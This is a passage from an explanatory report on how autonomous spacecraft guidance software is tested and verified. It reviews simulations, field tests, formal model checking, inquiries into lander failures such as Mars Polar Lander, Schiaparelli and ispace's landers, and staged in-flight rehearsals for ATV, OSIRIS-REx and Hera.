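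The asteroid's shape also limits what the total number of trials can prove. If a team tries ten shapes 1,000 times each and never misses, it has strong evidence about those ten shapes. But they are only ten samples of all the shapes Dimorphos might have had, which leaves an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate across possible shapes. The rubber duck was a useful test because an absurd shape can show whether the software depends on the asteroid looking ordinary.

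Chen and colleagues compared a rendered image with a real one from 73 minutes before impact, and invited readers to guess which was real. The resemblance supports the accuracy of the simulated camera at that distance. It provides little evidence about the modelled surface, because the asteroids were only a few pixels wide.

The in-flight tests mattered more for the simulated world, because they exposed the shifting alignment between the camera and the star tracker, which simulations with a perfectly steady camera mount could not have revealed. Richman and colleagues processed over 100,000 images from seven tests to measure the shift, then simulated the impact with and without correcting for it. Atchison and colleagues write that attitude errors of this kind would have lowered the probability of impact if left uncorrected.

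After each flight test, Chen and colleagues updated the simulation and reran it to refine their estimated probability of impact. Four days before the impact, The Columbian's *Why a NASA spacecraft will crash into an asteroid* reported that NASA put the odds of a miss at less than 10 per cent. A team needs only 29 simulated runs without a miss to support that figure. NASA had thousands of simulations, so it was probably allowing for possible errors in them or being cautious in public.

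### Cameras over the desert

A team can also test its sensors over real ground. NASA's Perseverance rover, launched in 2020, landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021 using the Lander Vision System, which matched camera images to a map made from orbit. During the parachute descent, the system had about 10 seconds to reduce a position error of up to 3.2 kilometres to 40 metres or less. The lander then used a stored hazard map to choose a safe place within reach.

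The main danger in such a system is a false match. An error of 3.2 kilometres in any direction leaves a square 6.4 kilometres wide to search, which contains 25,600 squares of 40 by 40 metres. If two ridges or craters look alike, the software could report, with high confidence, a position kilometres from the true one, and the lander would then use the wrong part of its hazard map.

JPL tested an early version in December 2014 on Xombie, a small rocket from Masten Space Systems that takes off and lands vertically. Xombie climbed a few hundred metres above the Mojave Desert, and the vision system's position estimates fed the software that steered it to a landing, so the test ran the full control loop on real hardware over real terrain. In 2019 a helicopter carried an engineering model of the Mars system over Death Valley and the Mojave. The system's estimates did not steer the helicopter, so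 those flights tested the estimates but not the landing decisions that would follow from them.

The two designs complement each other. The rocket tested the whole chain, but only over a small area and from low altitude. A helicopter can cover many kinds of terrain at different times of day, and engineers can use satellite navigation to check each match against the helicopter's true position. But a helicopter cannot reproduce the swinging of a lander under a supersonic parachute, or the dust and light of Mars. Repeated passes over one valley also share the same landmarks, so good matches there are much weaker evidence than the same number spread over different landscapes.

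Sensors for docking are easier to test indoors. Robot arms can move mock satellites along a simulated path in front of a real camera, usually at a reduced scale. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, 1 metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, so an arm that is 1 centimetre out of place introduces an error of 10 metres. Errors that large are a harsh test of whether the software tolerates bad data, but they make it hard to measure how accurately the spacecraft will dock.

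### Proof, and the deadlock of 1999

Simulation tests only a sample of the possible paths, but formal methods can cover all of them within a mathematical model. In model checking, engineers describe a program as a set of states and permitted steps, then specify a state it must never reach. For a docking craft, one forbidden state might be "final approach with the collision monitor switched off". A computer explores every state the model can reach and either proves that the forbidden one is not among them or produces a sequence of steps that leads to it.

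This is particularly useful when several parts of a program run at once. Two parts with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and ordinary tests may run the same few orders thousands of times.

NASA's Remote Agent was a program of this kind. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes its design before it flew on the Deep Space 1 probe. People supplied goals, a planner turned them into a schedule, and a part called the executive carried out the schedule. The executive ran a separate thread, or line of execution, for each timeline in the schedule. The camera's thread could start taking a picture only while the thread that controlled pointing was holding the target in view. In October 1995 a prototype completed a simulated entry into orbit around Saturn, replanning around many failures, including some unintended errors in the simulator.

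In May 1999 Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1. On the second day it failed to command the ion engine to stop thrusting. One thread had missed a signal and was waiting for it to come again, so the program stalled. This deadlock had never occurred in ground testing.

A small model shows how it can happen. Thread A checks whether an event has occurred (step 1) and, if it has not, goes to sleep until a signal wakes it (step 2). Thread B records the event (step 3) and sends the signal (step 4). The steps can interleave in six orders:

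| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | A sleeps, and the signal wakes it |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | A sleeps, and the signal wakes it |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | A sleeps after the signal has gone, and never wakes |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | A finds the event recorded and carries on |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | A finds the event recorded and carries on |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | A finds the event recorded and carries on |

A model checker tries all six orders and immediately finds the one that causes the deadlock. In real tests, the order depends on timing. If the gap between steps 1 and 2 lasts 10 microseconds, and the event falls at a random moment within a second, the deadlock occurs about once in 100,000 runs, so a thousand runs would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The fix is to make steps 1 and 2 indivisible, so that nothing can happen between them.

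In 1997, NASA researchers used a model checker called SPIN on part of Remote Agent's executive and found five errors. One was of the same type as the deadlock that later occurred in flight, but the flight deadlock was in a part of the program they had not modelled. After finding such an error, a team should search the rest of the program for the same pattern.

Size is another obstacle. A program with 60 independent on/off variables has about 10<sup>18</sup> possible states, and a computer checking a million per second would need more than 36,000 years to check them all. Practical tools avoid much of this work by checking groups of states together, but engineers often have to simplify the model as well, and the simplification may remove the fault they are looking for. Hobbs and colleagues consider formal methods for neural networks limited to small problems and short spans of time.

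A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Engineers could prove that a craft always retreats when its measured closing speed exceeds 0.2 metres per second, but the craft could still hit the station if the measurement was wrong. Formal methods are best suited to checking the logic of modes, permissions and timing, while simulation and field tests give better evidence about sensors and motion.

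### Independent review and late changes

Reviewers contribute most when they build their own models. For the Mars Smart Lander, Striepe and colleagues planned to cover each critical part of the descent with three simulations: one for rapid Monte Carlo runs, one for tests with real hardware, and a specialised one for that part alone. If two of them disagreed about the landing speed, at least one contained a mistake. But the team also planned to reuse models of the lander's systems from the first simulation in the second. An error in the parachute model could then appear in both, so their agreement would not show that the parachute model was correct.

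After testing, the team freezes the software so that the tested version is the one that flies. A complete freeze at launch would have been a mistake for DART, because some effects, such as the sensors' response to thruster firings, could be measured only in space. A team can freeze the code and the limits but keep a short list of parameters adjustable, each with an approved range and a list of the tests that depend on it.

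That list may be longer than the change suggests. Shortly before DART's impact, engineers retuned its thruster control to stop the spacecraft drifting off course. The thrusters could also shake the solar arrays, which spanned nearly 20 metres, and Atchison and colleagues report that the control system had needed extensive tuning to avoid this. New settings could therefore affect the arrays, image sharpness and the fuel supply as well as the drift.

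If there is no time to repeat the tests, the team has to weigh the known fault against the unknown effects of fixing it. DART's late change was justified because the drift had been measured, was growing and threatened the handover. The 2005 mission had no similarly urgent reason to reduce the gain, so the team should have flown the setting it had already tested. Reviewers can ask for the following evidence at a launch review, and the last column shows when the team has to produce it again.

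| Evidence | What reviewers should see | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A quantity, threshold, condition and response time for every limit | Any change to the objective or a limit |
| Fault list | Sensors that keep working badly, as well as those that stop | A new sensor, mode or escape path |
| Simulations | Software version, number of runs, ranges tried and every failure | Any change to the code, a gain, a threshold or the simulated world |
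| Simulated devices | A comparison of each model with measurements of the real device | A measurement that disagrees with the model |
| Processor and hardware tests | Closed-loop results, including timing | A change to timing, data formats or hardware |
| Injected faults | Faults forced at the worst moments, with the abort carried through to a safe state | A change to the monitor, the thrusters or the escape burn |
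| Field tests | Errors against a known true position, over varied ground | A new map, camera setting or matching threshold |
| Formal proofs | The properties proved and the code the model leaves out | A change to modes, permissions or parallel threads |
| Independent review | Each objection, with the evidence that answered it | Any change that undermines an answer |
| Final load | Proof that the code and parameters on board match the tested set | Every late parameter change, along with all the tests that depend on it |

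## Landings lost when the onboard rules misread events

Engineers reviewed the Mars Polar Lander's requirements, walked through its code and tested how it handled a failed sensor, but NASA still lost the lander on 3 December 1999. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software probably shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground because its rules let a jolt earlier in the descent count as a touchdown.

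### A touchdown signal at 1,500 metres

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that switched on when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two "on" readings in a row from any leg as a touchdown. The software could shut down the engines only after the radar had measured a height of 40 metres.

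The legs swung out at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the movement briefly switched the sensors on. In ground tests these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always did. For a signal of *T* milliseconds between those lengths, the chance was

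$$P = \frac{T - 10}{10}$$

or 20 per cent for 12 milliseconds and 60 per cent for 16. After the loss, engineers twice deployed all three legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures. JPL gives the signals as 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. Either deployment would have produced a false touchdown, because one leg was enough.

The software stored the result for each leg in a flag and never cleared it.

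| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored flag | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs deploy, about 1,500 m | On, twice in a row | Set to "touchdown" | Nothing, because shutdown was not yet allowed |
| A fraction of a second later | Off | Still "touchdown" | Nothing |
| 40 m, about a minute later | Off | Still "touchdown" | Passed the sensor as healthy and shut down the engines |

The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second at that height. According to Casani's *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000), without thrust it would have hit the ground a little over 2 seconds later at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4. One line of code, clearing the flag before each new check, would have prevented this. The team building NASA's next Mars lander, planned for 2001, added that line.

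The health check at 40 metres looked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. Engineers tested it with a stuck sensor, which the software correctly ignored, and this gave them some confidence in the design. Nobody tested a working sensor that switched on briefly and then recovered, although a misfire of 25 milliseconds could destroy the lander.

The mission's system requirements prohibited the software from using the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. Somebody left this rule out when copying the requirements into the software specification, so no test covered it. Another requirement, based on a lesson from earlier missions, was that the software start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant. The software was therefore already reading the sensors when the legs moved.

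The team had several chances to find the fault. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the code review two weeks later. In June 1998 technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing blocked the sensor signals, so the test did not reveal the fault. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check the sensors. They did not repeat the leg deployment, which was the test most likely to have caught the fault.

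Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior engineers listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. The fault was discovered only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and later saw the engines shut down.

The lander transmitted nothing during its descent, so the evidence for this explanation comes from ground tests. These make it almost certain that the engines would have stopped at 40 metres if the lander was still working at that height. Whether it was is unknown, and Casani, who chaired JPL's review board, told Congress that other causes could not be ruled out.

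### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

ESA's Schiaparelli lander sent data until seconds before it crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016, so its failure is much better documented. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the inquiry report by ESA's inspector general, traces the failure to a sensor that measured rotation. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag showing that it had reached its maximum.

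While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's angle as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The project team expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up for more than a second. At 150 degrees per second, a rate seen in preflight simulations, 15 milliseconds adds about 2 degrees to the estimated angle. The longer period adds 165 degrees, which was roughly the error during the landing and made the lander almost upside down in the state estimate.

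The parachute soon steadied the lander, and the radar correctly measured its distance from the ground. To turn this distance *R* into a height, the software used the estimated angle *θ* between the radar beam and the vertical:

$$h = R\cos\theta$$

The lander was 3.7 kilometres up, but because its angle estimate was wrong by 165 degrees, it calculated a height of about −3.6 kilometres. The rules for the rest of the descent all used that height.

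| Time after the parachute trigger | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 s | Switch on the radar and compare it with the rotation and acceleration data | They disagreed |
| 83 s | If they still disagree after 5 seconds of checking, use the radar anyway | A negative height entered the landing software |
| 86 s | Release the parachute below a calculated height | The parachute came off far too early |
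| 88 s | Start the thrusters | They fired correctly |
| 91 s | Stop the thrusters when height and speed together are low enough | They stopped at about 3.7 km |
| 125 s | | The lander hit the ground at about 150 m/s |

The thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* notes, but they fired for only 3. The shutdown rule used the lander's energy, which for each kilogram is

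$$E = gh + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

On Mars, a height of −3.6 kilometres makes the first term so negative that the lander would have needed to fall at more than 160 metres per second to bring the total up to zero. The rule was satisfied as soon as the software was allowed to apply it.

A bench test that spun the sensor faster than its range and timed how long the flag stayed up could have caught the first error, but nobody ran one after the supplier delivered the unit. The main contractor wrote its own model of the sensor for the simulations, and the supplier did not formally validate it. The contractor's parachute model also left out the way a canopy pulses when it opens at supersonic speed. NASA's more detailed model produced rotation rates above the sensor's limit in many runs. The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but that test would not have helped because it would have been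 subsonic, and the real parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound.

The inquiry board also recommended plausibility checks that don't require knowledge of how parachutes behave. These would catch a negative height above the ground, a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second, or an estimated orientation that has the radar pointing at the sky while it is receiving echoes from the ground.

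Such checks would have helped only if the software had a better response available. It had already detected a disagreement between its instruments, but its designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault. They also knew that the lander could not land without the radar, so the rule brought the radar back into use without checking the angle. The board believes that a backup mode could have used the radar to work out which way was down and still landed the craft safely.

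### A correct altitude rejected above a crater

On 26 April 2023, Japan time, the first lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace slowed to less than 1 metre per second and prepared to touch down. Its estimated altitude was zero, but the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the Moon. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. An object in free fall from 5 kilometres would hit the surface at about 127 metres per second.

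ispace (2023) traced the error to the moment when the lander crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high. The measured altitude rose sharply because the ground had dropped away, and the software had a rule for rejecting measurements that differed too much from its estimate. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the cliff as the rim of Atlas crater and confirms that the laser rangefinder's reading was correct.

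A simplified version of the rule shows why one jump was enough. If *z* is the measured altitude, *f* is the estimate and *G* is the largest difference allowed, the software accepts a reading only when

$$|z - f| \le G$$

Suppose that *G* is 1 kilometre and the estimate is 10 kilometres when the ground below the lander drops by 3 kilometres. The next reading is 13 kilometres, which differs from the estimate by more than *G*, so the software rejects it. After the lander descends another kilometre, the reading is 12 and the estimate is 9, so the software rejects that reading too. The difference never shrinks, because only an accepted reading could correct the estimate. In the actual landing, the rim accounts for about 3 kilometres of the final 5-kilometre difference, and the rest presumably built up while the estimate was going uncorrected.

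The rejected readings suggested that the rangefinder still worked, because they showed the altitude falling at the expected rate, whereas a broken rangefinder might freeze or produce scattered values. At the end, the estimated altitude was zero but the lander had not touched anything, which contradicted the estimate. A rule could have used either sign to start accepting the rangefinder's readings again.

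Trusting the sensor after every large disagreement is also unsafe. The spacecraft that hit its target in orbit in 2005 did this, and its receiver's velocity readings were wrong. Software can't tell from a disagreement alone which of two values is wrong. A second altimeter of a different type or a stored elevation map could help. The map would have let the software predict the 3-kilometre jump at the rim.

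The company had moved the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations, but by its own account they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. It would have caught the error by simulating a descent over the actual elevation profile, including the rim, with the flight software processing the altitude readings. The change of site did harm because the company did not update the tests to match, not necessarily because the new site was too dangerous to land on.

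### Two failures and a success in 2025

ispace's second lander, Resilience, hit the Moon on 6 June 2025 for a different reason. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* gives its last transmitted altitude as 193 metres and its speed as 42 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it would have needed thrust equal to nearly four times its weight on the Moon.

The rangefinder started giving valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #228*, says the readings became correct only about a kilometre up, while Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, puts the first reading below half a mile (about 800 metres). The rangefinder was a different model from the first lander's because the supplier had discontinued the old one.

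ispace (2025) found no fault in the guidance software. It also found no sign that technicians had mounted the rangefinder in the wrong direction or that the lander had been tilted. By elimination, it concluded that the device had probably either deteriorated during the flight or never performed as well as expected. Those explanations call for different remedies. Testing the flight unit before launch at realistic distances and speeds, over a surface as dull as the Moon's, would have exposed a device that was never good enough, but not necessarily one that later deteriorated.

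ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists recommendations that go beyond the hardware, including better supplier selection, more testing, better fault detection and navigation by comparing the terrain with stored maps. The task force included experts from NASA, ESA and Japan's space agency, but five of its twelve listed members worked for ispace or sat on its board, so it was not fully external.

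The task force also advised using leftover fuel to reduce the risk of landing. A lander that still had no altitude reading by a certain point could, for example, slow down early and descend gently until the rangefinder started working. Hovering on the Moon uses 1.62 metres per second of velocity change every second, so an extra 30 seconds would use about 49 metres per second. People would have to reserve that fuel before launch and write a rule for when to use it.

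Three months before the Resilience crash, on 6 March 2025, the American company Intuitive Machines' Athena lander came down near the Moon's south pole and ended up on its side. According to *IM-2 Athena Seen Obliquely*, a page by the LROC team, which runs the camera on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, the lander hit the ground faster than intended and came to rest in a crater 20 metres wide. Athena still sent back more than 400 megabytes of data.

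Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* reports three causes that chief executive Steve Altemus gave on an earnings call. Noise spoiled the laser altimeter's readings. The low Sun cast long shadows that made navigation less precise. The crater-recognition software relied on pictures taken from 100 kilometres up, which did not show how the craters would look from lower down in polar light. When the Sun is 5 degrees above the horizon, a rock 1 metre high casts a shadow more than 11 metres long, so the same ground can look very different at another time of day.

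This account is less detailed than an inquiry report and does not explain which readings the software accepted or how it used them. It does suggest testing the crater-recognition software on rendered images of the landing site from several heights, with the Sun where it would be on landing day. The company has since added altimeters of different types and a velocity sensor that does not depend on light.

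Four days before Athena's landing, another American lander, Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost, landed upright on a plain called Mare Crisium. During the descent, its software found hazards in camera images and twice moved the lander away from them. Mehta ranks the landing as the third most precise by a robot on another world. Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026) says that landing upright preserved the power and communications Blue Ghost needed to work through 346 hours of daylight.

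Blue Ghost shows that a lander can safely choose its own touchdown point within an area that people have approved. Its landing site, Mare Crisium, is fairly flat and much better lit than Athena's site at the south pole, so comparing the two landings is not fair. Hazard avoidance also depends on knowing the height, and a lander whose altitude estimate is 5 kilometres too low will not be able to use its hazard cameras properly.

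### What India changed between its two landings

India's Chandrayaan-2 lander crashed on the Moon in September 2019. Two months later, the government told parliament that the first phase of the descent had gone as planned, slowing the lander from 1,683 to 146 metres per second by the time it was 7.4 kilometres above the surface. In the second phase, the lander slowed more than its designers had allowed for. It therefore began the third phase outside the conditions it was designed for, and it hit the ground within 500 metres of its target.

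In 2023 S. Somanath, then chairman of India's space agency, ISRO, gave a fuller explanation. The engines had produced more thrust than expected, and the resulting error built up because the software could not correct it while the lander held a steady orientation for its camera to take pictures. The correction then required a faster turn than the software allowed. The lander was also aiming for an area only 500 metres square, which left it little freedom to trade distance for a slower, safer approach.

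The limit on turning rate made the lander easier to control, and the small target area kept it away from unknown ground, but together they left no acceptable way to recover from an ordinary error in thrust. Simulations with larger thrust errors, including errors that lasted through the whole picture-taking phase, would have shown the lander turning at its maximum permitted rate and still not turning fast enough.

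ISRO changed the limits and the hardware for Chandrayaan-3, which landed successfully on 23 August 2023.

| Feature | Change for Chandrayaan-3 | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Landing area | 4 by 2.4 km instead of 500 m square | Steering hard to reach one small spot |
| Guidance | Tolerates larger errors in thrust and path | Starting a phase outside its design conditions |
| Legs | Strong enough for a touchdown at 3 m/s | Landing slightly too fast |
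| Fuel | A larger reserve | Running out during a correction |
| Speed measurement | An added laser sensor | Relying too much on one estimate of velocity |

The new landing area was about 38 times as large as the old one. Somanath described the approach as failure-based design. Engineers asked what could fail on Chandrayaan-3, such as a sensor, an engine or a calculation, and designed the lander to survive it, whereas for Chandrayaan-2 they had concentrated on what had to work for the landing to succeed.

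ISRO made the best recovery among these missions, landing the same kind of craft after one failure. It made all its changes at once, so it is hard to tell from a single landing which mattered most. The wider landing area probably helped a lot, and it is also the easiest change to copy, though a mission that has to reach a particular crater has less freedom to use it.

NASA recovered from the loss of Mars Polar Lander more slowly. It cancelled the 2001 landing but kept the spacecraft, modified and retested it, and flew it as Phoenix, which landed on Mars in May 2008.

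### Sorting the causes

The cases fall into five groups, although some belong in more than one.

| Cause | Where it occurred | Sign in test data or telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| A limit drawn too tight | Chandrayaan-2's turning rate and landing area | A command stays at its limit while the error keeps growing |
| A plausibility check that discards the truth | ispace's first lander | The software rejects a long run of readings that agree with one another |
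| A signal accepted outside its valid phase | Mars Polar Lander | The touchdown flag is set while the lander is still on its parachute |
| A change made after testing | ispace's new landing site; Mars Polar Lander's corrected wiring | The latest test is older than the design it is supposed to cover |
| A sensor used beyond what it can measure | Schiaparelli; Athena; probably Resilience | Readings stay at their maximum, arrive late or become noisy |

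Schiaparelli also comes close to the second group. Its check was built on the same assumption as ispace's, that a disagreement meant a fault in the instrument measuring the distance to the ground, but in both cases that instrument was right. Schiaparelli's check did not discard the radar permanently, however.

Unlike the other causes, a late change does not bring down a lander by itself. Moving ispace's landing site did not damage the software, and correcting Mars Polar Lander's wiring was an improvement. The harm came from relying on tests run before the changes. Reviewers can spot this problem by comparing the dates of tests and changes, even if they don't understand the guidance equations.

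Six failures over 26 years are far too few to show how common each cause is. Engineers also know much more about some failures than others, because inquiry boards published detailed reports on the two Mars landers, while the explanations for the four lunar ones come mainly from the operators. The past year has added little evidence. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reported in late October that none of the four American robotic landers planned for 2026 had launched, and that China had postponed its Chang'e-7 polar lander until at least 2027.

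These cases also leave out the rules' successes. Landers that survived used similar rules, including touchdown sensors, limits on turning and filters for bad measurements, but no one holds an inquiry when a filter rejects a false altitude and the flight succeeds. If ispace had removed its filter, a single false reading could have made a later lander shut down its engines too high or brake too late. It is better to keep the filter and give it a way to readmit a sensor it has wrongly rejected.

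The signs in the table are useful after a failure only if the lander transmits them. Schiaparelli sent 8 kilobits per second during its descent, enough for investigators to follow the error from the parachute to the thrusters. The board still wanted future landers to choose more carefully what they send in each phase. Mars Polar Lander sent nothing during its descent, and JPL's top recommendation for the 2001 lander was to transmit data until touchdown.

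## Rehearsing in flight and widening the machine's authority

None of the lost landers could practise its final descent, because a lander that has started down has to land. A spacecraft visiting an asteroid or a space station can usually approach, stop and leave again, so its team can keep testing after launch.

Some things, such as Bennu's boulders or the heater that disturbed DART's camera alignment, cannot be learned before launch. The software may also change during the flight. Hera, ESA's follow-up to DART, left Earth in October 2024 without its final software. If it had waited, it would have missed a flyby of Mars and its journey would have taken years longer, as Thompson (2026) explains in *Rebooting a Spacecraft, 140 Million Kilometres From Home*.

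Teams usually move towards the real task in stages. They first test single functions on something the spacecraft cannot hit, such as a distant planet, and correct the simulation wherever it disagrees with the results. The spacecraft then flies the real approach as far as an agreed stopping point and backs away. People study the data and formally decide whether the next phase can begin, which is called a go/no-go decision. If they approve, the spacecraft may continue a little further on its own, with an escape ready that it has already tried.

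A team flying an impactor can follow only the first part of this procedure. DART's SMART Nav ran partly on a chip in the camera and partly on the main computer, so Chen and colleagues could test the two parts separately during the cruise. In one test the camera took images of Jupiter's moon Europa emerging from behind the planet, much as Dimorphos would later appear beside Didymos. The team used each test to correct the simulation and the parameters before the next one. But they could not rehearse DART's last hour, since nothing else along its route resembled a pair of small asteroids at close range.

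### ATV's three approaches

Europe's ATV cargo ship could rehearse almost everything. De Pasquale lists the rules for its first flight in 2008. The ship had to demonstrate each function before any safety-critical operation relied on it. Every step of the demonstration had to be safe in itself, and the success criteria had to show at least that the ship was behaving safely.

| Date in 2008 | What ATV did | What this allowed |
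|---|---|---|
| By mid-March | Far from the station, flew its avoidance manoeuvre and a separate burn resembling an escape | An approach to 3.5 km |
| 29 March | Held position 3.5 km behind the station, then escaped | A closer approach |
| 31 March | Retreated, held and resumed on command about 150 m beyond its last distant holding point, then went on to 11 m and left | Docking |
| 3 April | Docked | |

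Controllers had ATV rehearse its escape burn before they let it rehearse an approach or go near the station. The burn changed the ship's speed by 3.3 metres per second, within about 1 per cent of the commanded size and 0.26 degrees of the commanded direction.

They judged each approach in three ways. They compared the navigation data used to steer the ship with data from a second onboard source. They checked that the values the ship was controlling stayed within three standard deviations of the plan. They also checked independent measurements, such as those from the station's radar, against the same range, widened to allow for the instrument's error. This last check guards against a bad state estimate like the one in the 2005 collision.

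ATV passed by a wide margin. To get permission for the final approach, it had to stay inside a 7.5-degree corridor while it waited 250 metres from the station, and it drifted by no more than half a degree. By 12 metres from the station, it already met the mechanical requirements for docking. It was closing at less than 7 centimetres per second, less than 10 centimetres off to the side and tilted by less than 1 degree. Teams in Toulouse, Houston and Moscow reviewed the results before the station's managers approved the docking.

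At its docking speed, ATV needed about two and a half minutes to cover the last 11 metres, which it had never flown. De Pasquale acknowledges that the team assumed the ship would keep working there, because its control modes did not change within 20 metres of the station and its sensors became more accurate as it got closer. The assumption was reasonable, but conditions could still change over those last metres. Thruster exhaust, for example, could rebound more strongly from a station one metre away than from one 11 metres away. As a safeguard, ATV's monitor and the crew could still order it to leave.

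### Moving the decision at Bennu

The OSIRIS-REx team originally planned to make its go decision before the first rehearsal. It would set criteria for each rehearsal in advance, and if the spacecraft met them all, the decision would stand through sampling. When the team replaced lidar guidance with landmark navigation, it no longer had a basis for those criteria, because nobody knew how well the new method would perform at Bennu. Burns and Lauretta therefore postponed the decision until after the first rehearsal.

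On 14 April 2020 the spacecraft left orbit, made the first descent burn, called Checkpoint, and later backed away. The team had added this burn to the rehearsal to see whether the navigation software would settle on a good new estimate afterwards. Adding it made the rehearsal riskier, because the spacecraft had to fire its thrusters again to avoid Bennu, but without the burn the team would have had no images from the new path.

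The software recognised its landmarks and predicted a contact point 2.6 metres from the target. Before the rehearsal, the team had been 98.3 per cent confident that the error would stay within about 6.3 metres. On 11 August the spacecraft continued through the second burn, Matchpoint, and again performed within the expected limits.

A team that sets criteria after seeing the data can choose limits that its spacecraft has already met. The second rehearsal provided a check against this, as did the independent navigation experts who had reviewed the software before the first rehearsal. Setting the criteria before seeing the data would have meant approving the sampling on the basis of guesses. Neither rehearsal could test the hazard decision at 5 metres or reveal how soft the ground was.

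In 2018 Japan's Hayabusa2 autonomously aborted a descent rehearsal at the asteroid Ryugu, and it touched down successfully the following February. An unplanned abort like this is useful because it tests the decision to retreat under real conditions, which OSIRIS-REx's clean rehearsals could not do, and exposes a problem while the spacecraft can still try again.

Hayabusa2's team later drew on its touchdown experience to plan a flyby of another asteroid. According to *Overview of Hayabusa2 extended mission's flyby of Near-Earth Asteroid (98943) Torifune* (2026), people on the ground would help with navigation until 12 hours before the encounter. The spacecraft would then correct its own course until 5 minutes before the encounter, aiming to pass 1 to 10 kilometres from the asteroid's centre.

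### Hera's tests on Earth and Mars

The gravity of Didymos and Dimorphos is too weak for Hera to orbit them in the usual way, so it flies past them in long arcs at about 12 centimetres per second and fires its thrusters every three or four days to turn back. ESA's *Virtual flying lessons for Hera asteroid mission* explains that planners chose arcs on which a small error in a burn would still leave Hera at a safe distance. *The Asteroid Framing Cameras on ESA's Hera mission* (2026) gives the planned phases.

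| Phase | Weeks | Distance from the asteroids |
|---|---|---|
| Early characterisation | 6 | 30–20 km |
| Payload deployment | 2 | 30–20 km |
| Detailed characterisation | 4 | 20–10 km |
| Close operations | 6 | 20–5 km |
| Experimental | 4 | 20–1 km |

The minimum distances were still approximate when the instrument teams wrote their plans. *HyperScout-H* (2025), a paper on another of Hera's cameras, puts the closest approach in the fourth phase at 4.5 kilometres and mentions five very close flybys in the last phase.

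Hera changes how it navigates as it gets closer to the asteroids. From far away, the software compares the edge of Didymos with a predicted sphere. Within about 10 kilometres of Didymos, it uses the average position of the sunlit pixels, much as DART did. When Hera is less than 2 kilometres from Dimorphos, that asteroid fills the picture, so the software follows boulders and craters from one image to the next. It has no map of them, unlike OSIRIS-REx, which carried a catalogue of landmarks.

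ESA originally planned to start by running this system from the ground. Autonomy would become necessary after Hera released its two CubeSats, the small satellites Milani and Juventas. Califano's (2023) thesis on Hera's fault detection describes a plan in which autonomy would increase as the distance shrank and become complete only in the experimental phase.

Within days of launch, controllers tested the pixel-averaging method on images of Earth and the Moon, which stood in for the two asteroids. Testing of feature tracking had to wait. Its developer, the Spanish company GMV, had tried it on a robotic test bed in Madrid, but there had been no time before launch to run it on the full-scale replica of Hera in Bremen.

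Hera's feature-tracking software had its first real test on 12 March 2025, when the spacecraft flew past Mars. GMV's *Hera’s bold Mars flyby* (2025) describes worry in the control room that the test might push Hera into safe mode and make it lose scientific observations. ESA accepted the risk because feature tracking would give it more options near the asteroids. It ran the software for 20 minutes on about 25 images, taken 48 seconds apart. The software can follow up to 100 features but calculates Hera's position from only the best six. ESA's *Hera asteroid mission tested self-driving technique at Mars* (2025) reports that the software found features it had never seen before and lost none of them.

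The test showed that the software could run on the flight computer without stalling it and could track unfamiliar ground in real images. It was much weaker evidence of accuracy near Dimorphos, because Hera was thousands of kilometres from Mars and moving far faster than it will at the asteroids. GMV's engineer wrote that performance "was not the main goal".

Mars was also an easy target in one respect, because the software needs an accurate prediction of its target's rotation and Mars turns steadily at a rate astronomers know very well. Hera's first close-up images, released in November 2026, show that DART's impact flattened one face of Dimorphos and that the asteroid now tumbles chaotically, according to GMV. That rotation will be much harder to predict, and a bad prediction could make the software count the asteroid's motion as Hera's own.

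### Starting Hera's autonomy early

Before Hera arrived, its team replaced the flight software. Thompson reports that engineers tested the new version for a year and a half, including 50 days on the replica in Bremen. He reports that they also rehearsed all the autonomous behaviour that Hera would need. In July 2026 they uploaded the software across 140 million kilometres and rebooted Hera twice, once for each of its two redundant processing streams.

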